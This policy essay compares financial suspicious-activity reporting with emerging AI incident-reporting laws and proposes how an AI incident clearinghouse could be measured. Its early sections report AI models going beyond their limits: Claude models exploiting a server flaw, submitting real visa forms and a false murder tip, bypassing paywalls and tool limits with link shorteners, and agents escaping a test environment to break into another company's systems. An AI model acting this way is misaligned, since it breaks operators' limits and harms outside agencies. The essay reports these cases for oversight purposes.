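# Designing a government clearinghouse for frontier AI incident reports: lessons from suspicious activity reporting

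## How suspicious activity reporting works and what AI developers must report today

Suspicious activity reporting is the system under which banks and similar firms confidentially tell a government office about transactions they suspect involve crime. Most countries have run some version of it for decades. Since 2025, a few laws have required frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, to tell a public authority about serious safety failures in those models. A clearinghouse is an office that collects such reports from many developers, assesses them and passes on what others need to know. Governments have so far built only parts of one for AI, but finance has long had working clearinghouses, and their record is the best available evidence on how to design the AI version.

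### Anthropic's October 2026 disclosure

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, is a small example of what such an office would receive. It describes unintended actions by the company's Claude models during testing and internal work. Models exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, worked around restrictions to reach data behind a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get past limits in a web-reading tool. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic did not name them, but officials and reporters soon identified two.

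One was the State Department. Anthropic had told a model to fill out a practice copy of a government form, as Hoefer recounts in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (2026). When the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form on the department's live site and submitted it. It submitted 20 incomplete visa applications this way, one in May and 19 in August, according to *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026). The department processed none of them and said its systems were never compromised.

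The other was the Philadelphia police. At 11:27 p.m. on 18 July, a Claude Haiku 4.5 model that was generating and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages filled in the tip form on the department's unsolved-murders site. It wrote that it recalled seeing someone matching the description near the scene. The model's instructions prohibited logging in, making purchases and entering personal data, but not submitting forms. According to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026), Anthropic found the tip on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it, and told the police nine days later, on 7 October. The police called the delay unacceptable, although they had flagged the tip as spam and never passed it to homicide investigators.

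Anthropic judged the real-world impact of all these cases minimal, and nothing in the two accounts contradicts that. The cases are useful because they show that someone has to decide which office should receive such reports and what it should do with them. Anthropic briefed the White House, notified each agency about its own case and then told the public. Each agency could fix its own web form, but no recipient had standing responsibility for checking whether other developers' models were doing the same thing on other forms, or for warning the agencies that ran them.

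### The path of a bank's report

Banks have established procedures for reporting suspicious activity. In an invented but ordinary case, a customer of an American bank deposits $9,500 in cash each day from Monday to Thursday, then wires $37,000 of the $38,000 to a company abroad on Friday.

American banks file two main kinds of report. One is the currency transaction report, which a bank must file within 15 days if a customer's cash deposits or cash withdrawals total more than $10,000 in one business day. The rule applies whether or not anything looks odd, so it covers large cash deposits from a legitimate business such as a car dealer. Our customer deposits $9,500 a day, so the bank files no currency transaction report.

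Filing a suspicious activity report (SAR), which many countries call a suspicious transaction report, requires judgement. A bank must file one when it knows, suspects or has reason to suspect that transactions worth $5,000 or more involve the proceeds of crime, have no apparent lawful purpose, or aim to evade the reporting rules. Splitting up cash to stay below the $10,000 reporting threshold is itself a crime, called structuring, and is one of the most common reasons to file a SAR.

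The report begins as an alert. The bank's monitoring software might have a rule that flags three or more cash deposits of between $8,000 and $10,000 within a week, and the third deposit, on Wednesday, triggers it. An analyst checks what the customer does for a living and what the deposits usually look like, and looks for an innocent explanation. Very often there is one, and the analyst closes the alert with a note. Here the customer runs a small cleaning business that has never taken in more than $3,000 a week, so the analyst passes the case to an investigator inside the bank. The investigator pulls the older statements, finds the Friday wire and recommends a report, and a compliance officer decides whether to file it.

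A bank must file a report within 30 days of first having facts that could justify one, or within 60 days if it cannot identify a suspect. This period starts when someone reviewing the activity has reason to suspect it, not when software flags it. If the matter is urgent, the bank must also telephone the police or another suitable agency immediately.

The finished report has fixed fields (names, account numbers, amounts, dates) and a written narrative explaining why the bank finds the activity suspicious. The bank must not tell the customer about the report. It files the report electronically with the country's financial intelligence unit (FIU), the office that receives and analyses these reports and passes the results to investigators. In the United States, the FIU is the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the Treasury. Britain's is part of the National Crime Agency,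 a police body.

The report enters a database at FinCEN, where it may go unread for a year. It is useful because federal agents, tax investigators, state police and prosecutors with access to the database can find it by searching for a name, address or account number. Suppose that eight months later a tax investigator is looking into the foreign company that received the wire. A search for the company's name brings up the cleaning business, which the investigator had never heard of. The investigator asks the bank for the supporting records, which the bank must keep for five years and hand over on request. The SAR serves only as a lead and stays out of court, where the bank statements are used as evidence instead.

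Two features of this path are relevant to AI. First, a fixed threshold is easy to apply and gives every filer the same instruction, but anyone who knows the threshold can stay under it, as the depositor did. A duty that relies on the filer's judgement can catch the depositor, but it depends on how well the filer judges and what the filer is afraid of. Most of the AI duties now in force rely on judgement. Second, the bank files once, and every agency with access searches the same copy.

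### Who must report AI incidents, and to whom

AI developers have no such single place to send reports. Three American states and the European Union have passed laws that require reporting, and the table shows where these laws stood in December 2026.

| Law | Who must report | Recipient | Deadline | Duty applies from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Frontier developers | Office of Emergency Services; in imminent danger, a suitable authority such as the police | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | January 2026 |
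| New York RAISE Act | Frontier developers | New office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Frontier developers | Illinois state authorities | 72 hours | Start of 2027 |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | EU AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | "Without undue delay" | August 2025 |

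California is the only state whose duty to report AI incidents is already in effect. Developers must report any "critical safety incident", which the statute ties closely to death, injury or catastrophic risk. The *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* web page of the state's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) links to a confidential portal where developers and members of the public can file reports. Large developers also use the portal to submit summaries of any assessments they have made of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. These summaries are the closest equivalent in AI law to currency transaction reports, because they are due on a schedule whether or not anyone suspects a problem.

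SB 53's 24-hour notice goes to whichever authority suits the danger, such as a police force or public safety agency, so the Office of Emergency Services may not be the first to hear of the worst events. A bank that telephones the police about an urgent case is in a similar position, except that it must still file a full report with FinCEN.

New York's governor signed the final version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 27 March 2026. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California, and gives rulemaking power to a new office within the state's financial regulator, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a law firm's client alert. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* adds that the office must set up two reporting channels, one of them for critical safety incidents. As in California,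 members of the public may also report. According to the insurance publisher IRMI, a report must contain only the date, the reasons the event qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the developer was using the model internally at the time. A SAR requires considerably more. The office could require more through its rules, and it would probably have to before it could compare incidents across developers.

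Illinois's SB 315 has the same 72-hour window and essentially the same definition of an incident (Fischer and Presta, 2026). *AI Goes Off Script*, their comparison of the reporting laws, does not identify the Illinois office that will receive the reports.

In Europe, the reporting duty covers providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The AI Act presumes that a model poses such risk if it was trained with more than 10^25 computing operations. The Act doesn't set a reporting deadline in days, but a voluntary code of practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, sets deadlines for the companies that sign it: two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment.

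The European duty also had its first real test in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI reported the break-in to the AI Office, which found the report insufficient and opened an investigation. Fischer and Presta say it remains unclear whether OpenAI had to report at all, because the Act's definition of a serious incident may not cover a hack that killed nobody and disrupted no critical infrastructure. The Commission's guidance includes cybersecurity breaches among serious incidents, but it is not binding.

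The same doubt applies to the American state laws. In Fischer and Presta's reading, no case of a model breaking out of its limits has so far clearly met the laws' definition. If that is right, neither the visa applications nor the police tip triggered a legal deadline. Had the deadlines applied to the tip, they would have run from 28 September, when Anthropic discovered it. California's 15-day limit would have expired on 13 October, and a 72-hour limit on 1 October. Anthropic told the police on 7 October, six days before the first deadline and six days after the second. But the delay the police complained about lasted 81 days, 72 of which passed before Anthropic knew there was anything to report. A deadline that runs from discovery cannot shorten that part of the delay. The 30-day deadline for banks has the same limitation, which is one reason supervisors inspect banks' monitoring software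 as well as their filing dates.

### The federal position

No federal statute clearly requires any of this. Instead, there is a demand from the White House, a reporting process still being developed and a set of voluntary practices. Their terminology can mislead because the Trump administration says "super intelligence", or SI, where nearly everyone else says AI. In these documents, the term does not imply a system smarter than people.

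President Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force, in early October 2026, the week after a meeting with the heads of the largest AI companies (CBS News, 2026, *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*). Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. The other leaders are Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission; Scott Kupor; and Emil Michael, under secretary of war for research and engineering. The Force has no statutory authority (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*).

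Anthropic's disclosure came within days. On 9 October the Force responded that AI companies must disclose incidents involving their models and fix them, calling this a national security obligation, not a voluntary step. The statement named no penalty or means of enforcement, Aydogan reported. The Force's leaders then warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". On 15 October the Force held its first official meeting and adopted a charter. This gave it 120 days, until mid-February 2027, to work out how the government should handle AI, according to Gold's *White House's AI task force gets to work* (2026). The members also commissioned a report from the president's science advisers on three areas of risk, including "model control and accountability". They discussed no new laws or rules, according to a White House account cited in Stan's *Super Intelligence Force starts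 work with a 120-day clock* (2026).

So for now, political pressure is the only basis for calling reporting "mandatory." That may be enough for a while, because a frontier developer has many reasons to keep the White House content, and Anthropic had briefed it before the Force made any demand. But political pressure is a poor basis for a permanent office, because a developer's lawyers cannot look up what the obligation covers or when it has been met.

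Michael is responsible for turning the demand into a procedure by building a system through which developers warn the government early about breaches, hacks, jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards) and other problems. In mid-November Michael was still discussing standard protocols with the companies. At the same meeting the Force urged federal agencies to limit regulatory liability for 12 months for companies that report voluntarily, a sharp change from the October warnings. The account of that meeting comes from Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, a software vendor's news page that gives inconsistent dates for the meeting, so the details deserve some caution.

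*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), voluntary guidance from the federal agencies NIST, NSA and CISA, sets out ten practices in five stages: prepare, detect, respond, recover and report. The reporting stage covers coordinating with affected parties, notifying the government and sharing information publicly. The guidance centers on "control incidents", in which an AI agent takes significant uninstructed actions that breach limits set by its operator. It also covers near misses, which fall short of an incident but create a foreseeable or imminent risk of one. Hoefer thinks the visa applications look a lot like a control incident, and that seems right because the operator had confined the task to a practice form and no outsider had tricked the model into leaving it.

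The guidance covers much more than the state laws, since a control incident need not hurt anybody or even involve an outside party. (The NSA (2026) made this slightly less clear in its press release of 20 October, which refers to actions "with real-world impacts".) The guidance also advises developers to open channels for outsiders to report anything odd they notice. It is less complete on severity. It has each developer score its own incidents and lists incident severity scores as future work, so two developers following it faithfully could report the same event to the government with different scores.

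Little since then has settled the open points. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a bulletin of 2 November, announced a report on a May workshop with more than 400 participants and still lists information sharing and the division of responsibilities among developers, deployers and users as future work. On 3 December the Justice Department published guidance for prosecutors on judging the compliance programmes of companies that develop, deploy or use AI. According to EconoTimes' *Justice Department Sets Corporate Compliance Guidance for Super Intelligence* (2026), officials stressed controls on agents, real-time monitoring of their impact and independent testing. The guidance gives developers another reason to keep good records but does not establish a body to receive them.

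A large developer that operates in all these jurisdictions and suffers one plainly serious incident in January 2027 could owe reports to offices in California, New York, Illinois and Brussels. If it also follows the voluntary practices, it would notify NIST, the NSA and CISA, and Michael's process would add an eighth recipient. The developer might owe fewer reports if there were a federal standard that New York and California found acceptable. The New York office can approve federal laws or guidance as an alternative standard for incident reporting, as the law firm Davis Polk notes, and California's statute has a similar provision.

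### Reporting on customers and reporting on oneself

An AI developer looks for incidents in much the same way as a bank looks for suspicious activity, where software raises alerts, reviewers dismiss nearly all of them, and a few become reports. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search for cases in which Claude had broken into real outside systems during tests. An automated first pass covered roughly 481 million transcripts and flagged 9.2 million of them, about 2 per cent, for signs of internet access. Claude itself then reviewed the flagged transcripts. The search found four incidents, or one for every 2.3 million transcripts reviewed, and Anthropic already knew about all four.

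A bank's SAR is usually about a customer, whereas a frontier developer's incident report is usually about the developer's own model, test set-up or engineering mistakes. If the customer turns out to be laundering money, the bank loses an account, and the secrecy of the SAR keeps the customer from finding out who reported it. A developer's candid account gives the date on which the company discovered the failure, what its staff knew and which safeguards fell short. Hoefer observes that a plaintiff or a prosecutor would find all of that as valuable as a safety researcher would. Banks also file on their own dishonest employees, and developers could report users who misuse a model, but the events that have driven the law and politics of 2026 are overwhelmingly ones that developers would be reporting about themselves.

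Self-reporting also removes a check that finance gets almost automatically. When money moves between banks, two compliance departments have a chance to notice it, and an FIU can compare their reports. The logs of a developer's internal tests usually exist in only one place. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, found three of the four break-ins but missed a batch of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. The company came across that batch in August while gathering material to share with METR, an outside evaluation group, and found in it a fourth incident dating from January. Without METR's review, this might have taken longer. Victims are not much of a substitute for a second institution with its own records. The Philadelphia police had the false tip in their own system for 81 days, filed as spam, and learned what it was when Anthropic told them.

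## What happens to suspicious activity reports after they are filed

The SAR on the invented cleaning business became useful eight months after the bank filed it, when a tax investigator searched for a company's name. Published estimates of how often real reports prove useful range from a fraction of 1 per cent to nearly 90 per cent, mostly because people count different things and divide by different totals.

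### FinCEN's totals for 2025

In the year to September 2025, American firms filed 4.8 million SARs and 21.5 million currency transaction reports, according to FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025*. SAR filings have grown every year since 2022, when there were 4.3 million. About 335,000 institutions and other filers send FinCEN some type of report.

FinCEN gave investigators and other customers about 540 analytical reports during the year, or roughly one for every 8,900 SARs. That ratio understates how much SARs are used, because a single analytical report can draw on many filings and most users search the database directly, without involving FinCEN's analysts. Staff at 464 agencies can search it through a tool that FinCEN provides, and they ran 2.52 million searches. Some federal agencies also hold the data in their own systems, where they ran another 61.38 million.

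The total of 63.9 million comes to about 13 searches for every SAR filed that year, which overstates use just as badly. A search counts even if it finds nothing, and nobody may read the reports it does find. At IRS Criminal Investigation, the criminal branch of the US tax authority, searches far outnumber investigations. Its *Bank Secrecy Act (BSA) Metrics FY25*, named after the 1970 law behind both kinds of report, puts the branch's searches at more than 3.9 million. Its *Annual Report 2025* lists roughly 2,000 special agents and 2,792 new investigations, so the branch ran about 1,400 searches for each investigation it opened. Software presumably ran most of these searches.

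### The share of reports that anyone uses

A usage rate is the share of filed reports that somebody later opens, follows up or relies on. Most studies measure only one of these three events.

In 2018 the Bank Policy Institute, which lobbies for large American banks, surveyed 19 of its members about their work in 2017. Their assets ranged from about $50 billion to more than $500 billion. Together they reviewed some 16 million alerts and filed over 640,000 SARs, about one for every 25 alerts. The institute's *Getting to Effectiveness* reports that law enforcement asked follow-up questions about a median of 4 per cent of SARs and an average of 0.44 per cent of currency transaction reports.

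The 4 per cent is the median bank's rate, so it may differ from the share of all 640,000 SARs. It also covers only members that recorded such inquiries. More importantly, a bank knows only about the investigators who contact it. The tax investigator in our example asked the bank for its records, so that SAR would count. An investigator who read a SAR and ruled out a suspect would never call the bank, and the SAR would look unused. Investigators therefore probably read more than 4 per cent of these banks' SARs.

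The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, used system logs for its *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024). Firms filed roughly 167 million currency reports between fiscal years 2014 and 2023, and law enforcement agencies accessed about 9 million of them, or 5.4 per cent, through FinCEN's portal. The auditors could include access through the agencies' internal systems only for 2023. In that year, agencies accessed about 4 million of the decade's reports, less than 3 per cent, through the portal or their internal systems.

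These logs can overcount or undercount the reports that people read. The IRS system records an access whenever a page that includes the report loads, even if the investigator was looking at something else on the page. FinCEN's portal lets a user download 5,000 reports at once. But a user can also read the main details on the search results screen without opening the report, and the portal doesn't record that.

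An office that judged reports by the access logs alone would also overrate those that name many parties. In 2023 agencies accessed 52.4 per cent of the currency reports that named more than 50 parties, but only 2.3 per cent of those that named between one and five. The longer reports turn up in more searches because they contain more names, but officials told GAO that the very long ones are hard to interpret and tend to produce false matches.

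The 5.4 per cent figure does not apply to SARs, because most currency reports describe lawful business. According to GAO, firms reported more than 900,000 instances of structuring, the offence our depositor committed, each year from 2019 to 2023. From 2019 to 2022, agencies accessed structuring SARs through the portal more than 450,000 times a year. One SAR can account for several accesses, and some of the SARs accessed were old, so these figures do not give a usage rate. They do suggest that investigators turn to SARs much more readily than to currency reports.

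### The share of cases that involve a report

Government agencies usually count how many of their cases involved a report. Of the investigations that IRS Criminal Investigation opened in 2025, 11.7 per cent began with a Bank Secrecy Act filing, and 88.6 per cent had at least one such filing associated with the main subject.

Of the 2,792 investigations, 11.7 per cent is about 327. About 292 of those began with a SAR and 30 with a currency report. GAO found a similar average for currency reports in 2020–2022, at 35 a year. At this one agency, a year's filings led to one new investigation for every 16,400 SARs and one for every 700,000 or so currency reports.

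The 88.6 per cent mostly reflects reports that added to what investigators knew about someone they already suspected, or that merely happened to exist. Two-thirds of the new investigations had a currency report on the main subject. But the currency reports filed in 2023 named nearly 11 million business customers, so a restaurant owner who comes under suspicion for unpaid payroll tax may well have several on file already. Interpreting the 88.6 per cent would require the same percentage for similar taxpayers whom nobody suspects, which the IRS metrics do not include.

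FinCEN's review also includes FBI figures, which show how the same records can produce both a high number and a low one.

| FBI programme | SARs that included its subjects, 2025 | Active investigations linked to a SAR or currency report |
|---|---|---|
| Complex financial crime | 14,167 | 38.8% |
| Organized crime and drugs | 2,173 | 47.6% |
| Public corruption | 1,990 | 27.4% |
| Transnational organized crime and foreign terrorist organizations | 1,166 | 32.8% |
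| International terrorism | 636 | 15.1% |

Depending on the programme, between 15 and 48 per cent of active investigations had a link to a report. The SARs in the table add up to 20,132, or 0.4 per cent of the 4.8 million that firms filed that year. The 0.4 per cent is only approximate, because one SAR may appear under two programmes and the other agencies' cases are missing. Still, the two kinds of percentage are compatible, because there are vastly more reports than cases:

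share of reports used = (cases × share of cases with a report × reports per such case) ÷ reports filed

The number of investigators limits the share of SARs that can be used, however good the reports are. The FBI's 20,132 SARs concerned 8,318 subjects, or about 2.4 SARs per subject. If the IRS had used 2.4 SARs in each of its 2,792 new investigations, it would have used about 6,700, or 0.14 per cent of the year's filings, even though every investigation would have drawn on SARs. To use a tenth of the year's SARs at the same rate, American agencies would need 200,000 such cases a year.

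Some cases draw on hundreds of reports. Investigators reviewed 16,172 reports in the 37 prosecutions nominated for FinCEN's law enforcement awards in 2025, an average of 437 per case. Agencies nominate their most impressive cases, so that average doesn't represent ordinary work. But it shows why matching individual reports to individual cases can miss the value of a large collection, in which a pattern may appear only across hundreds of filings.

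### Figures from Britain and the rest of Europe

European estimates are higher than the American counts, though still low. Europol, the EU's police agency, found in *From Suspicion to Action* (2017) that authorities further investigated about 10 per cent of suspicious transaction reports, a share that had barely changed since 2006.

An average of this kind mixes countries that count different things. Dutch firms report "unusual" transactions, and the Dutch FIU decides which of them are suspicious. FIU-the Netherlands' *FIU Annual Review 2017* (2023) records about 361,000 unusual transaction reports for that year. Dividing by all of these gives a much lower usage rate than dividing by only the suspicious ones, for the same police work. The review also describes a use that would not appear in counts of arrests or convictions. The police, prosecutors and the city of Amsterdam worked together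 on hotel and catering businesses in the city centre, and the city refused permits to some of the businesses as a result.

Maxwell and Artingstall's *The Role of Financial Information-Sharing Partnerships in the Disruption of Crime*, a 2017 study for the London security think tank RUSI, gives another widely cited estimate, that 80 to 90 per cent of suspicious reporting was of no use to active investigations. The estimate came from interviews with past and present heads of FIUs, according to Money Laundering News' *U.K. Think Tank Report Criticizes International AML Reporting Regimes*, so it is an informed judgement rather than a count. It also covers only active investigations, so a report that helps to start a case three years later counts as useless. Even so, it leaves 10 to 20 per cent of reports useful, several times the American banks' 4 per cent.

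Britain's financial intelligence unit received 866,616 SARs in the year to March 2025, according to the National Crime Agency's *SARs Annual Report*. The agency sends the most sensitive ones to investigators and makes nearly all the rest available for law enforcement to search.

The British government has also tried to measure results in money. The Home Office's *Economic Crime Plan 2* (2025) estimates that SARs helped to deny suspected criminals £230.4 million in the year to March 2023, or 36 per cent of all the assets that authorities denied them. This is a better measure than the number of reports somebody opened, but the estimate is uncertain. The same document attributes £272.6 million in that year to just one type of SAR, in which a firm asks for a legal defence before it goes ahead with a transaction it suspects. That is more than the figure for all SARs, so the two analyses must define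 or record successes differently.

Firms made 57,666 of these requests in 2024–25, about 7 per cent of all British SARs, according to a newsletter for insolvency practitioners, IPA's *UKFIU SARs Annual Report 2024-25 and updated SARs guidance* (2026). The firm is asking officials for a decision while a transaction waits, so its report is far more likely to get attention than a SAR without a request. IPA also reports a record £382.6 million in assets denied that year, although the number of SARs fell by 0.6 per cent. A few large cases can raise that total substantially, so it is weak evidence of what happens to a typical report.

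### What low usage means

Investigators think of the reports as a collection to search. Nobody can know in advance which names will matter, so the collection has to include many that never will. GAO surveyed all 327 law enforcement agencies with direct access to currency reports, and 60 per cent responded. From the replies, it estimated that 96 per cent of agencies had used currency reports between January 2021 and January 2024, and that 91 per cent considered them important to investigations or prosecutions. In GAO's *Anti-Money Laundering* (2020), more than 72 per cent of staff surveyed at six federal agencies said they used Bank Secrecy Act reports in investigations.

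Old reports have modest value. Agencies accessed 5.7 per cent of currency reports through the portal within three years of filing. For reports from 2014, the only year with nine years of data, the share had reached 7.6 per cent. If other years follow the same pattern, about a quarter of the reports that agencies access within nine years are first accessed more than three years after filing.

Some of the benefit may come even if no one reads the reports. Officials told GAO that criminals know about the $10,000 rule and change their behaviour to avoid it. Our depositor did so, and the attempt led to the SAR. The rule therefore contributed to the case even though the bank never had to file a currency report.

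FinCEN's own evidence that users are satisfied is weaker. In its 2025 survey of about 1,400 database users, 91 per cent of those who query the data said it was valuable for detecting and deterring crime. According to a footnote, response rates were below 80 per cent and FinCEN had not analysed how the people who did not reply might differ. The actual rates may have been much lower, since GAO's *Anti-Money Laundering* (2024) found that FinCEN's surveys from 2018 to 2022 had response rates of between 2 and 10 per cent. The survey may therefore overstate satisfaction, because people who rarely find anything in the database have little reason to reply.

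The critics doubt that even honest praise from users proves much. In *28.7 Million Reports, 275 Investigations*, an article for the libertarian Cato Institute, Anthony (2026) compares investigators to people who receive a subsidy and naturally call it beneficial. Anthony mainly argues that if most reports help only after the police have noticed a crime, the police could get the same records from the bank with a warrant, and there is no reason to make banks report on millions of customers beforehand. Anthony also recounts that a former FinCEN director asked what the FBI did with the data and was told it was a good place to find a suspect's verified name and address.

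The headline number in that article needs correcting. Anthony had no IRS total for 2025 and estimated 2,631 investigations from earlier years. The article applies the share that began with a SAR to get 275, but compares that with 28.7 million reports of every kind. Using the actual total and counting investigations that began with any kind of report gives about 327, or one for every 88,000 reports, which does little to help FinCEN's case. This figure covers only one agency, and the FBI numbers in the review do not show how many cases began with a report.

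The IRS figure does not conflict with FinCEN's survey, in which 86 per cent of respondents said the data had helped to open a new investigation or examination, although Anthony sees a direct conflict between the two. An investigator who opens ten cases, one of them because of a SAR, will truthfully answer yes, even though the other nine began some other way.

The argument about timing is much harder to answer, at least for currency reports. An estimated 91 per cent of agencies told GAO that they could have used bank records instead, and 51 per cent said they could have done so with similar efficiency. The argument is weaker for SARs, because an investigator seeking a warrant must already know which bank and which customer to ask about. The tax investigator in our example had never heard of the cleaning business, so could not have sought a warrant for its records. A store of SARs is hardest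 to replace when a search turns up someone the investigator did not know about. Nobody can say how often that happens, because most agencies do not record what a report contributed to a case.

A low usage rate cannot show whether the reporting system is worth its cost, because it does not measure the value of the reports that are used. Suppose that a report costs $500 to write, file and store, and that investigators use 0.4 per cent of them. Each used report then has to be worth $125,000 on average for the system to break even. A report that helps break up a large fraud could easily be worth that much, unlike one that only confirms a suspect's address. The rate also does not distinguish reports that might have mattered from those that banks filed mainly to protect themselves, a practice known as defensive filing.

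Usage rates are more informative when compared across different kinds of report within one system. In 2023 agencies accessed 9.8 per cent of recent currency reports from money services businesses, such as cheque cashers and money transmitters, but only 2.7 per cent of those from banks and other deposit-takers. Over a longer period, they accessed 1.5 per cent of reports that named petrol stations. Such gaps suggest where a government could require fewer reports without losing much useful information. GAO advised FinCEN to reduce the number of currency reports that go unused, for instance by raising the $10,000 threshold set in 1972, but did not recommend abolishing the reports. Had the threshold kept pace with inflation, it would have been about $72,880 in 2023, and filings would have been at least 90 per cent lower in every year since 2014.

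### A measure for an AI incident office

Much of this evidence applies poorly to an office that hears from only a handful of frontier developers. Such an office should be able to open every report, so the share it opens would be uninformative. The share of cases with a linked report would be even more misleading, because with so few developers, almost every serious incident would soon involve a company that had filed before. The office could then announce a rate near 100 per cent without having learned anything useful from the earlier reports.

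The argument for keeping a large store of unread reports is also weaker for AI. An investigator can find a SAR years later by searching for a name or account number. Two AI developers may describe the same failure in quite different words, so a later search may well miss the connection if nobody read their reports when they arrived. AI incident reports will probably also lose value faster, because developers replace their models within months, although a new model can have the same fault as an old one.

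The most useful measure for the office would be the share of each year's reports that led somebody other than the filer to act. A report would count if an agency repaired a vulnerable web form because of it, or if a warning based on it led another developer to check its own models. It would not count if recipients only opened or acknowledged it. A report on the visa applications that Claude submitted to the State Department would count if the department changed its form or another developer checked for the same behaviour. The office should count again after one year and after three, since some reports will make sense only when a second one arrives, and it should give separate figures for each type of report.

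This action rate can also mislead, because it can rise while an office gets less warning of serious incidents. Suppose an office receives 400 reports in its first year, and 24 of them (6 per cent) lead to action. Ten serious incidents come to light that year, and for seven of them the office already held a report of the same kind of failure. It then narrows its rules to reduce unproductive reports. The next year it receives 100 reports, and 20 of them (20 per cent) lead to action. Ten more serious incidents come to light, but only three resemble anything in an earlier report.

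The 6 per cent was the better result, although it looked wasteful. To guard against this misreading, the office should also publish the share of serious incidents for which it had an earlier report, counting only reports of the same failure, not just from the same company. With ten incidents a year, a single case moves that share by ten percentage points, so a short account of each incident would be more informative.

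## Why firms file too much or too little, and how penalties and protections change it

A bank can be fined tens of millions of dollars for failing to report a money launderer, but it is not fined for reporting an innocent customer. A compliance officer who is unsure therefore has good reason to file, and such defensive filing probably accounts for many of the SARs that nobody reads. An AI developer's report describes its own failure, so a developer that is unsure may have better reason to keep quiet. The same economic model can explain why banks file too much and why AI developers might file too little.

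### How fines make banks cry wolf

The model comes from the economist Előd Takáts, whose *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (2006) was the first formal analysis of money laundering enforcement. It covers a single transfer, which is either laundering or legitimate. The bank pays to examine the transfer and gets a strong or weak signal of laundering, which is usually right. It then decides whether to file a report, which also costs money. The government sees only whether the bank filed, then decides how hard to investigate. If it proves that a transfer the bank did not report was laundering, it fines the bank.

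Real SARs contain a narrative, but Takáts assumes that a short report cannot convey how doubtful the bank was. Takáts also assumes that nobody can later establish how suspicious a transfer looked at the time, so the government cannot excuse an honest misjudgement. In this model, the government never fines a bank for reporting a legitimate transfer.

Suppose that 2 per cent of the transfers a bank examines are laundering and that the signal is right 90 per cent of the time. Out of 1,000 transfers, 20 are laundering, and 18 of those give a strong signal. But 98 of the 980 legitimate transfers also give one. The bank therefore sees 116 strong signals, of which 18, or 15.5 per cent, are laundering. Among the 884 weak signals there are two launderers, or 0.23 per cent. In general, if *a* is the share of transfers that are laundering and *d* is the accuracy of the signal:

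probability of laundering after a strong signal = *ad* ÷ [*ad* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *d*)]

probability of laundering after a weak signal = *a*(1 − *d*) ÷ [*a*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *a*)*d*]

If the bank files only on strong signals, investigators get 116 reports, each with a 15.5 per cent chance of being right. If it files on everything, they get 1,000 reports, each with a 2 per cent chance, the same as for any transfer before a report is filed. The extra 884 reports include the two launderers that selective filing misses, but investigators can no longer tell which 116 transfers looked suspicious. With these numbers, Takáts's equations imply that the government would prosecute about seven times as many launderers under selective filing as it would if the bank filed on everything or nothing.

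The bank files when doing so costs no more than the fine it expects to avoid:

chance of discovery × fine × probability of laundering ≥ cost of filing

If a report costs $2,000 and the government has a 50 per cent chance of uncovering a launderer the bank did not report, a strong signal is worth filing once the fine reaches $2,000 ÷ (0.5 × 0.155), or about $26,000. A weak signal is worth filing once the fine reaches about $1.77 million. The bank files nothing if the fine is below both amounts, only strong signals if it is between them, and everything if it is above both.

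These numbers are illustrative, and fixing the chance of discovery at 50 per cent is a large simplification. In the full model the government chooses its own effort, and with these numbers it would investigate a reported transfer about 69 times as hard as an unreported one. The chance of catching an unreported launderer would then be at most about 1.5 per cent. The lowest useful fine would be at least $884,000, and the highest at least $61 million. The calculation therefore shows how the incentives work, but not how large a fine a legislature should set.

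The fine must also be large enough to make examining transfers worthwhile for the bank. With these probabilities, no single fine works if examining a transfer costs more than 7.84 times as much as filing a report, because any fine large enough to make the bank examine transfers would also make it report every one. At $2,000 a report, that limit is $15,680 per transfer, and few banks would spend that much examining one. If software cuts the cost of a report to $10, the limit falls to about $78. Takáts expected technology to make crying wolf worse for this reason, and AI developers have especially good tools for writing reports cheaply.

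The model also implies that fines should fall as the crime becomes more harmful. A government that takes the harm more seriously investigates more, which raises the chance of discovery, so a smaller fine gives the bank the same incentive. Takáts thinks the United States instead raised fines while investigating more after the attacks of 11 September 2001.

### Why AI developers may keep quiet

An AI developer also faces legal risk when it files a report, because regulators and plaintiffs can use what it admits. Suppose this risk adds an expected $100,000 to the cost of each report, bringing the total to $102,000. The table shows the smallest fine that would make each firm file, with all other assumptions unchanged.

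| Filer | Cost per report | Weak signal (0.23%) | Strong signal (15.5%) | Certain of a serious incident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank | $2,000 | $1.77 million | $26,000 | $4,000 |
| AI developer | $102,000 | $90 million | $1.3 million | $204,000 |

California's SB 53 caps the penalty at $1 million per violation. Even if the developer expects to pay the full $1 million, it doesn't report on a strong signal, because it reports only if it thinks the chance of a serious incident is at least 20 per cent. Without the legal harm, the threshold would be 0.4 per cent. The model therefore predicts that developers won't report, even though it predicts a very large number of reports from banks.

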